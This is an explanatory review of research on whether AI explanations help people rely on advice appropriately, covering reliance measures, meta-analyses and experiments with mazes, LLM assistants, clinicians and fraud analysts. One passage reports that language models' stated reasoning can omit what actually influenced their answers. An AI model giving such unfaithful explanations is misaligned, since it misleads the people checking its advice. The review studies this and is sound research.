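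Six other students could explore several explanations and ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one was willing to deploy the model. Six people are too few to show that such questions protect users, but the result is close to that for students who saw the model itself. In both parts of the study, the students only said what they would do, and none had to accept or reject the model's advice about a particular defendant.

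## Do explanations help people follow a model only when it is right?

An explanation that makes people follow a model more often will also make them follow its mistakes more often, unless it helps them see which advice is wrong. To find out which happens, researchers have to watch people make decisions and know what each person would have decided without the model.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure from older research on human advisers. A person makes a first decision alone, sees the model's advice, and then makes a final decision. The researchers ignore every case where the first decision and the advice agree. If a doctor suspects cancer and the model agrees, her final diagnosis of cancer doesn't show whether she relied on the model or on her own judgment.

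The remaining cases give two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases that end right, among those where the person was first wrong and the advice was right. It shows how often people accept a correction they need.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases that end right, among those where the person was first right and the advice was wrong. It shows how often people keep a correct answer despite bad advice.

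AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 1 for somebody who relied on the model perfectly. A person who ignored all advice would have a self-reliance of 1 and an AI reliance of 0, so neither number means much without the other.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose a person makes 100 yes/no decisions with a model's advice. Both are right at first in 50 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the model is right in 30, and only the person is right in 10. The person alone would therefore score 60% and the model alone 80%. The table shows how the cases might end if the person changes an answer only when the model disagrees:

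| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases without explanations | Cases with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 8 |

Explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%. When a person's first answer is wrong and the model is right, explanations increase how often the person switches to the model's answer, from 15 of 30 cases to 24 of 30 (relative AI reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.8). But when the person's first answer is right and the model is wrong, the person keeps that answer less often, in 2 of 10 cases instead of 5 of 10 (relative self-reliance falls from 0.5 to 0.2).

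The explanations did not make the person better at telling good advice from bad. She followed the model in half of the disagreements without explanations and in 80% with them, and in both cases the rate was the same whether the model was right or wrong (with explanations, 24 of 30 and 8 of 10). This is easy to check in a yes/no task, because the two measures add up to 1 whenever people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Here they add up to 1 both with and without explanations.

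Accuracy rose only because the model was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{50 + 30 \times \text{AI reliance} + 10 \times \text{self-reliance}}{100}$$

If the person had been right in 30 of the disagreements and the model in 10, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy from 70% to 64%. So an explanation that persuades people to follow the model whether or not it is right will look helpful in an experiment with a good model and harmful in one with a bad model.

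Even with the good model, the person's 76% was below the 80% they would have reached by following every piece of advice. Perfect judgement about when to follow it would have given 90%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and model together do better than either alone, so 76% would not qualify.

The six-point gain is also a net figure, nine extra corrections minus three right answers that the person gave up. If giving up a right answer does more than three times as much harm as missing a correction, the explanations made things worse overall. Schemmer and colleagues think there is also an ethical difference between a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of the model and one who would have missed the cancer anyway.

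### Three meanings of over-reliance

Researchers do not agree on how to count these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, comparing the advice with the final decision without considering what the person first thought. Another ten used the relative measures. The last two used the "dominance" view, assessing whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed. Under this view, accepting a needed correction is called "beneficial over-reliance", so over-reliance is not always a fault.

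This makes published rates of over-reliance hard to compare. The 100 decisions give very different figures under three definitions:

| Definition of over-reliance | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final decisions, as a share of all cases with wrong advice | 15/20 = 75% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Right answers given up, as a share of cases where only the person was right | 5/10 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
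| Right answers given up, as a share of all disagreements | 5/40 = 12.5% | 8/40 = 20% |

The first definition, which is the traditional one, counts the 10 cases that the person would have got wrong anyway as errors caused by the model's influence. The second is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The third appears in the list of formulas at the end of Raees and Papangelis's review, although the main text describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance of 20% and 90% for the same behaviour.

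Many experiments also report measures that cannot show whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but a high rate of switching is good only if the model's answers are right.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of situations. Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and about 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven simulated the AI system instead of building one. Most measured isolated decisions with a known right answer, so they provide little evidence about how a loan officer's habits change over a year of using the same tool.

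The two-step procedure, which 20 of the experiments used, may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Asking people for a first decision may make them think harder or make them reluctant to back down, whereas many real tools show their advice at once.

### When explanations change which advice people follow

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with a model's advice. For half of the participants, the advice came with LIME explanations, shown as highlighted words. The model was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong exactly half the time, which gave them plenty of mistakes to study.

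| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 29.6% | 71.9% | 53.9% |
| Advice with LIME | 38.9% | 69.5% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the first group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time and a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time, so they seem to have ignored most advice, whether it was right or wrong.

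Participants who saw explanations showed some ability to tell right advice from wrong, following right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, which is the pattern explanations are supposed to produce. But the evidence is thin. The rise in AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the difference in final accuracy was not. The fall in self-reliance was not significant either, which Schemmer and colleagues take to mean that people weren't just following the model more. However, the test result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so a real fall could have gone undetected. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire would not have detected whatever change there was.

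Other experiments look more like the 100 decisions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations that included similar examples had a relative AI reliance 0.3% to 32.9% higher than people who saw only feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval). But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation (95% interval). The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The intervals are too wide to show whether the gain outweighed the loss.

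*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language for a model whose advice drew on several kinds of input. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the model gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain therefore came from cases where the advice was right. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

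### The average effect on accuracy

Two meta-analyses have pooled experiments of this kind. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 33 studies from 27 articles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers nine articles. Both were limited to classification tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers.

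Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the meta-analyses convert each result into a standardised effect. This is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies from person to person:

$$\text{standardised effect} = \frac{\text{mean with explanations} - \text{mean of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means that explanations raised average accuracy by 5 points. (Both meta-analyses use a version with a small correction for studies with few participants.)

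| Comparison | Source | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no support | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice and no support | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained advice and advice alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained advice and advice alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

People clearly do better with advice and explanations than with no support, but most of that benefit seems to come from the advice. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, adding explanations to the advice would raise average accuracy by about 0.9 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person given both would be more accurate than a random person given only the advice about 52.5% of the time.

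Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in high-risk studies, but only 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) and not significant in low-risk studies. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the overall effect to 0.07, no longer significant. A small benefit is still possible, since the interval for the low-risk studies extends to 0.14.

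The two analyses also defined explanations differently. Haag counted a model's advice as unexplained even if it came with a confidence score, such as "87% sure", while the 2022 analysis counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation. If confidence scores help people, explanations will look less useful under Haag's definition than under the 2022 one.

Explanations may still help or harm in a particular setting even when the average effect is near zero. In the 2022 analysis, the expected range for the true effect in a new study was −0.59 to 0.74, which includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

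These figures measure only accuracy, which is their main weakness as evidence about appropriate reliance. Across the 100 decisions, accuracy rose by six points with no improvement in judgement. Most of the advice in experiments is right, so a slightly persuasive explanation could produce an effect of 0.09 without helping anyone notice a mistake. An effect of zero is ambiguous too, because the gains from accepting more good advice can cancel out the losses from accepting more bad advice. Haag acknowledges that accuracy leaves out decision time, mental effort and long-term learning, which could also justify an explanation or count against it.

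### People and a model of equal skill

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments reporting benefits from explanations, the model was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, people with explained advice 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. An explanation could raise accuracy in such a task just by persuading people to agree with the model more often, and using the model alone would have been more accurate still.

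They therefore chose tasks where people and the model were about equally good, so that nobody could do well just by agreeing with the model. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each task, and unassisted people had scored 87% and 85% in trial runs. The third task used 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), on which the model scored 65% and people had scored 67%. The study had 1,626 participants. In the review tasks, they could earn bonuses for scores higher than they would get by copying the model.

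Everyone who received advice also saw the model's confidence. Some saw nothing more, while others also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, or explanations of the model's top two answers. For the beer reviews, the results were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with advice and confidence | 89% |
| People with advice, confidence and a LIME explanation of the recommended answer | 88% |

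People and the model together did better than either alone, on all three tasks and with every kind of advice. But explanations did not improve performance significantly more than a confidence score did on any of the tasks.

On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy by 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found the model's mistakes about books easy to spot and learned to rely on it less because they saw the correct answer after every decision. The model made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT questions, so these patterns may depend on the particular items.

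The LSAT result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the explanations did not come from the model. The researchers took explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for every other answer. When the model chose a wrong answer, participants therefore saw a competent human argument for it. These explanations were plausible but not faithful to the model, so they gave no information about what had gone wrong in its calculation. The experiment shows that a good argument for a wrong answer can mislead people, but it did not test whether a faithful account of the model's reasoning would have warned them.

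The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave the case for the second-best answer only when the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with uncertain advice, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A person who rejects an answer still has to find the right one. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who used the adaptive version found the AI's assistance helpful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

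### A clear model with large mistakes

People can miss a model's mistakes even when they see exactly how it works, so poor explanations cannot be the whole problem. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated house prices with help from regression models. Some saw a clear model, which showed its calculation, and others saw a black box, which showed only its predictions. The models also differed in how many features they used.

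People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but the researchers did not find that they followed its predictions more closely. People who saw a clear model were also less able to detect and correct its large mistakes.

This is surprising, because a clear model should make mistakes easier to find. Someone who sees that a model adds £80,000 to its estimate for each bathroom can work out that it will overvalue a tiny flat with four bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely reason is information overload. A person busy following the arithmetic may not notice that the flat is unusual.

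The result shows that a participant can do well on a simulatability test and still fail to notice when the model is badly wrong, because predicting the model's estimate does not require knowing what the flat is worth. Designers often expect the two abilities to go together. An unfaithful explanation cannot account for the failure, since the display of a clear linear model shows the model's actual calculation.

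Price estimates need a different measure of reliance, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. A common one, the weight of advice, is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If someone first values a flat at £400,000, the model estimates £600,000 and the person settles on £450,000, the weight is 50,000/200,000 = 0.25. That may be too little if the flat is worth £600,000 and is about right if it is worth £450,000. An average weight, like an average rate of agreement, therefore doesn't show whether people follow the model only when it is right. Researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model is far off, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did.

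### Clinicians and biased advice

Professionals might do better than crowd workers estimating house prices, who have little expertise and little at stake. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment with hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases that included chest X-rays. Some clinicians received advice from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making one diagnose pneumonia in older patients because of their age. Some also saw heatmaps explaining the model's advice.

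The clinicians were more accurate with advice from an ordinary model and less accurate with biased advice. The heatmaps did not clearly reduce the harm from biased advice, even though they could give clinicians a reason to reject it by highlighting areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

The clinicians did not diagnose each case before seeing the advice, so the experiment measures accuracy under wrong advice, not relative self-reliance. They also worked from written cases and had no chance to examine a patient or ask a colleague, as they might in a hospital. But they knew how to read a chest X-ray, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the failure.

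## What makes people check an explanation instead of accepting it?

In many of the experiments described so far, people accepted wrong advice even when an explanation gave them a chance to notice the mistake. Researchers disagree about why. Some think checking usually takes more effort than it is worth, and others think most explanations contain nothing a person could use to check the answer. Still others think people judge too quickly and have to be made to think.

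### The effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often without realizing it. Someone who receives advice can accept it, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the advice.

An example with invented figures shows how the best choice can change. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, a right answer is worth 10 points, and effort also costs points. Checking always reveals a mistake, and the person then has to solve the problem alone. The last three columns show the average number of points left after subtracting the cost of effort:

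| Problem | Cost of solving | Cost of checking | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 8 | **9** | 8.8 |
| Hard | 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | **8.2** |
| Hard, with a harder explanation | 4 | 2 | **8** | 6 | 7.2 |
| The same, but a right answer is worth 20 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 | **17.2** |

An explanation makes no difference on the easy problem, because a person does best to solve it alone with or without one. On the hard problem, a person without an explanation does best to accept the advice, including its mistakes. An explanation makes it worthwhile to check the advice instead. If the explanation is harder to follow, accepting the advice is best again, unless the reward rises.

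Vasconcelos and colleagues tested predictions like these in five maze experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

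In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit and the other half also saw the path. In mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, seeing the path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, it made them accept wrong suggestions less often and seemed to improve their accuracy. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25 × 25 mazes. Perhaps the path saved too little effort there, but their framework can't be used to calculate in advance how much is enough.

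The researchers then varied the explanation. Written directions ("left, up, right, up...") took more effort to follow than a highlighted path. Other versions made mistakes easier to see by ending the path at the wall or colouring the part beyond it blue. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation took less effort to use. In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance also fell when people earned more money for right answers. In the last experiment, 76 people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

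These results are good evidence that over-reliance is not simply a fixed human bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task, as with the law school questions that Bansal and colleagues used. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, whereas a real model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

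### Whether an explanation can confirm the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper draws a comparison with computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Colouring a large network with three colours so that no neighbours match can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each pair of neighbours. Similarly, a person can check a solution to a maze by following the path shown, or check that Einstein was born in Ulm by reading a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia.

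A feature attribution rarely helps people check whether a model's prediction is right. Suppose an attribution correctly shows that an applicant's debt added 0.20 to a model's refusal score. The loan officer then knows how the debt affected the score, but still doesn't know whether the applicant would repay the loan.

An attribution can also give a credible reason for a wrong answer. In Fok and Weld's example, a model labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review concludes that the film was terrible. To discover the mistake, a person has to read the whole review, which is the task the model was supposed to help with.

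A model's answer may be right even if its explanation looks wrong. A lung-cancer model that highlights something outside the lung has probably made a mistake, but the patient may still have cancer. A doctor who rejects the model's advice then has to make the diagnosis without its help. No explanation can fully confirm a prediction about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome partly depends on events that haven't happened yet.

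Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's advice. People and the AI together did better than either alone in all five tasks where verification was possible, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, advice and confidence scores without explanations produced the same result.

This pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to test the theory, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification in studies that already had results. All five successes also came from mazes or question-answering tasks, so something else about those tasks may have helped.

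They propose a more direct test that nobody had yet run. Suppose a person has to decide which of a maze's three reachable exits is nearest. Showing only a path to the recommended exit should not help much, because the person would still have to find the shortest routes to the other two. Showing the shortest paths to all three should help.

If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less for a single decision than people often assume. A model might quote a passage that proves its answer even though it reached the answer another way, and a person could use the quotation to confirm the answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help people debug a model or learn over time what it can do.

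### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are interface features that make people think analytically about a decision. One design makes people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice, and another makes them wait for it.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people less likely to follow correct advice. So at least part of the effect may have been general scepticism rather than a better ability to recognise mistakes.

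Participants trusted and liked the designs least when those designs helped them perform best, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could reject the most effective ones.

The forcing designs helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. However, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no significant differences in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition. Its 288 participants used an AI system to decide on loans, with explanations but no forcing designs, so the trait may matter only when an interface demands extra thought.

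Buçinca and colleagues' results don't rule out the idea that people accept advice to save effort. Accepting advice saves less effort when a person has already worked out an answer or has to wait anyway, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing designs. The results also support the earlier concern that asking people to decide before they see the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, may itself change how much they rely on it.

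### What people already believe

People also judge an explanation by what they already know. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while using an AI's predictions and explanations in two tasks. The participants drew on intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI's limits. A loan officer, for instance, might feel that an applicant will repay, that income should matter more than postcode, or that the model can't know about the applicant's new job.

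Feature-based explanations increased participants' over-reliance without improving their decisions. Fok and Weld suggest this might happen because an attribution that matches a person's intuitions reassures them, while one that doesn't is easy to explain away. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey explained away plots with the wrong feature names by inventing reasons for them.

Explanations that showed similar examples led to better decisions than feature-based explanations, and helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone. This result fits poorly with a strict version of Fok and Weld's theory, because a similar past case can't prove what will happen in a new one. But a similar case does give people evidence about the answer itself, and Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification. In the 2024 experiment on explanation styles described earlier, however, examples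 seemed to make people more willing to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model usually follows its answer with a few sentences giving reasons to believe it. Tests with planted hints have found that a model's stated reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. A person can often still check the reasons, because they contain factual claims.

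Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participants still agreed with that answer at the end.

The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with two possible answers to every question. A fictional assistant called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Some of its replies included an explanation, some included links to three sources, and some included both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and their resulting accuracy over right and wrong replies together:

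| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(With the answer alone, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

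Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But adding an explanation to a reply with sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, almost as high as with no sources.

Participants opened at least one source on only 26% of the occasions when they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The difference may partly reflect who chose to look. People also spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1), and everyone received the same payment however well they did. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, we would expect them to check little under these conditions.

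Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could see the mistake without opening anything. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

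### Evidence on the same screen

People might check explanations more often if they didn't have to leave the page to do it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people evaluate a language model's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

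One group saw explanations of the model's verdict, another saw explanations of what made the model more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
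| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in all three groups could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations did not significantly change how often they used correct or wrong verdicts. The explanations partly replaced the evidence, since people given explanations were less likely to open all the documents. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

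Participants in Warren and colleagues' study looked at the evidence far more often than Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on links. Warren and colleagues think that showing the evidence on the same screen made it easier to check, which fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort. They also note that the explanations referred to the documents and that fact-checking may have seemed more important than answering trivia questions. A controlled test would have to give two groups the same evidence, one through links and the other on the same screen.

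The study also can't show that access to evidence reduced over-reliance, because every group had that access. The lower rate of accepting wrong answers is partly due to the choices participants were given. Theta's users had to work out the right answer to avoid a mistake, whereas these participants only had to ask for more research. The researchers added that option because people in early sessions had focused on the documents and ignored the AI.

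### Adapting explanations to trust

People who distrust a model may need a reason to consider its advice, and people who trust it too much may need a reason to doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an assistant could give people the reason they needed when they needed it. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants made a decision alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

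Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the assistant show an explanation supporting its advice when trust was below 5, and reasons why the advice might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Showing either type all the time was less effective, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

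They also tested this with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 people answering the science questions. Adapting the explanations reduced how often people rejected right answers when their trust was low, from 65.1% to 44.4%, and how often they accepted wrong answers when their trust was high, from 56.4% to 42.4%.

The effects are large, but the groups were small. The comparison also includes only moments when trust was low or high. Because the explanations may have changed people's trust, those moments could involve different kinds of people in each group. The method would also be difficult to use outside an experiment, because people rarely report their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, but their estimates were poor at detecting low and high trust.

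Participants who saw the supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. To test the delay alone, the researchers made people with high trust wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice, without any new information. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. For people with low trust, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking had little effect. Time alone may be enough to make people reconsider advice they trust too readily, while people who distrust the advice may need a reason to accept it. But the message appeared before the advice, so it didn't give people with low trust extra time to think about the advice.

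### Which evidence separates the accounts

The maze experiments suggest that people sometimes check an explanation without being forced to. In the large mazes, the highlighted paths reduced over-reliance even though nobody made the participants follow them.

The 10-second pause is evidence against the idea that people go wrong only because they lack the means to check. It gave them no new information, so they must already have had some knowledge that could have helped them reject wrong advice. Theta's contradictions are similar evidence. Comparing 213 million with 430 million is easy and enough to refute the answer, but a person has to notice that there is something to compare. Weighing effort against benefit could also explain this, if people who were paid a flat amount saw no benefit in reading carefully.

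The effort and verification accounts are harder to separate, because both predict that showing people a path through a maze will help. An experiment that paid people more to predict loan defaults from feature attributions could separate them. If effort is the main obstacle, higher pay should make people use the attributions better. If Fok and Weld are right, people might study the attributions for longer but still be unable to tell which predictions were correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues' payment experiment can't settle this because it used mazes, where a careful look always reveals the answer.

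The effort checking takes and the attention people give an explanation therefore seem to affect whether they check it, and the explanation's content limits what checking can achieve. A pause or a bonus is unlikely to help much if the explanation contains no evidence about the answer and the person has no relevant knowledge.

### Does expertise help?

Expertise should make an explanation easier to check, because the person checking has to recognise a right answer. Anyone can see that a path goes through a wall, but judging a heatmap of a prostate scan requires knowing where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour.

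Most of the evidence comes from novices, however. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because they require no special knowledge, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer. Warren and colleagues recruited crowdworkers and caution that experts may use explanations differently. An accountant checking a figure in her own field might notice a contradiction at once, or she might be so sure of her own view that she doesn't read the explanation.

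Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors are an exception, but there were only 20 in each group. The researchers recruited them through an online platform and excluded anyone who did little better than chance, in case they had lied about their qualifications. The remaining doctors were right 74% of the time without advice, but still accepted more wrong diagnoses when they trusted the AI more.

In Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the clinicians could read chest X-rays, but heatmaps did not clearly protect them from biased advice. We would expect this from Fok and Weld's argument. A heatmap can highlight the lungs whether a diagnosis of pneumonia is right or wrong, so an expert still has to examine the X-ray to find out.

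## How should a team test explanations in its own setting?

A team can't tell from the average results of other people's experiments whether explanations will help its own staff, because the effect varies with the task, the model and the people. Two studies of fraud checks at a large online retailer show how a team can test this itself, and how easily the design of the test can change the result. Both studies used the same three professional analysts and the same explanation methods.

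### Two tests with the same analysts

The retailer's model gives every order a risk score. The system automatically approves orders with low scores and declines those with high scores, and analysts review most of the orders in between. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts past orders from this middle band, half of them fraudulent. In the first stage, the analysts saw only each order's data. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they saw an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models), and listed the six features that contributed most to the score. The analysts reviewed 200 orders in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method.

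*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 orders per condition and the real fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could now escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work. Two new conditions showed fake explanations. One listed six features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4.

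The follow-up's main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would bring in:

$$\text{lost revenue} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of honest orders declined} + 3 \times \text{value of frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{value of all honest orders}}$$

The researchers estimated these weights from sales data and the analysts' advice. Approving an honest order counts for four times its value because customers come back. Declining one loses 0.8 times its value, because the researchers assume that half of these customers will pay another way and only 10% will leave for good. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Escalated orders count as correct but add ten minutes to the decision time.

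| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Lost revenue, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
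| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

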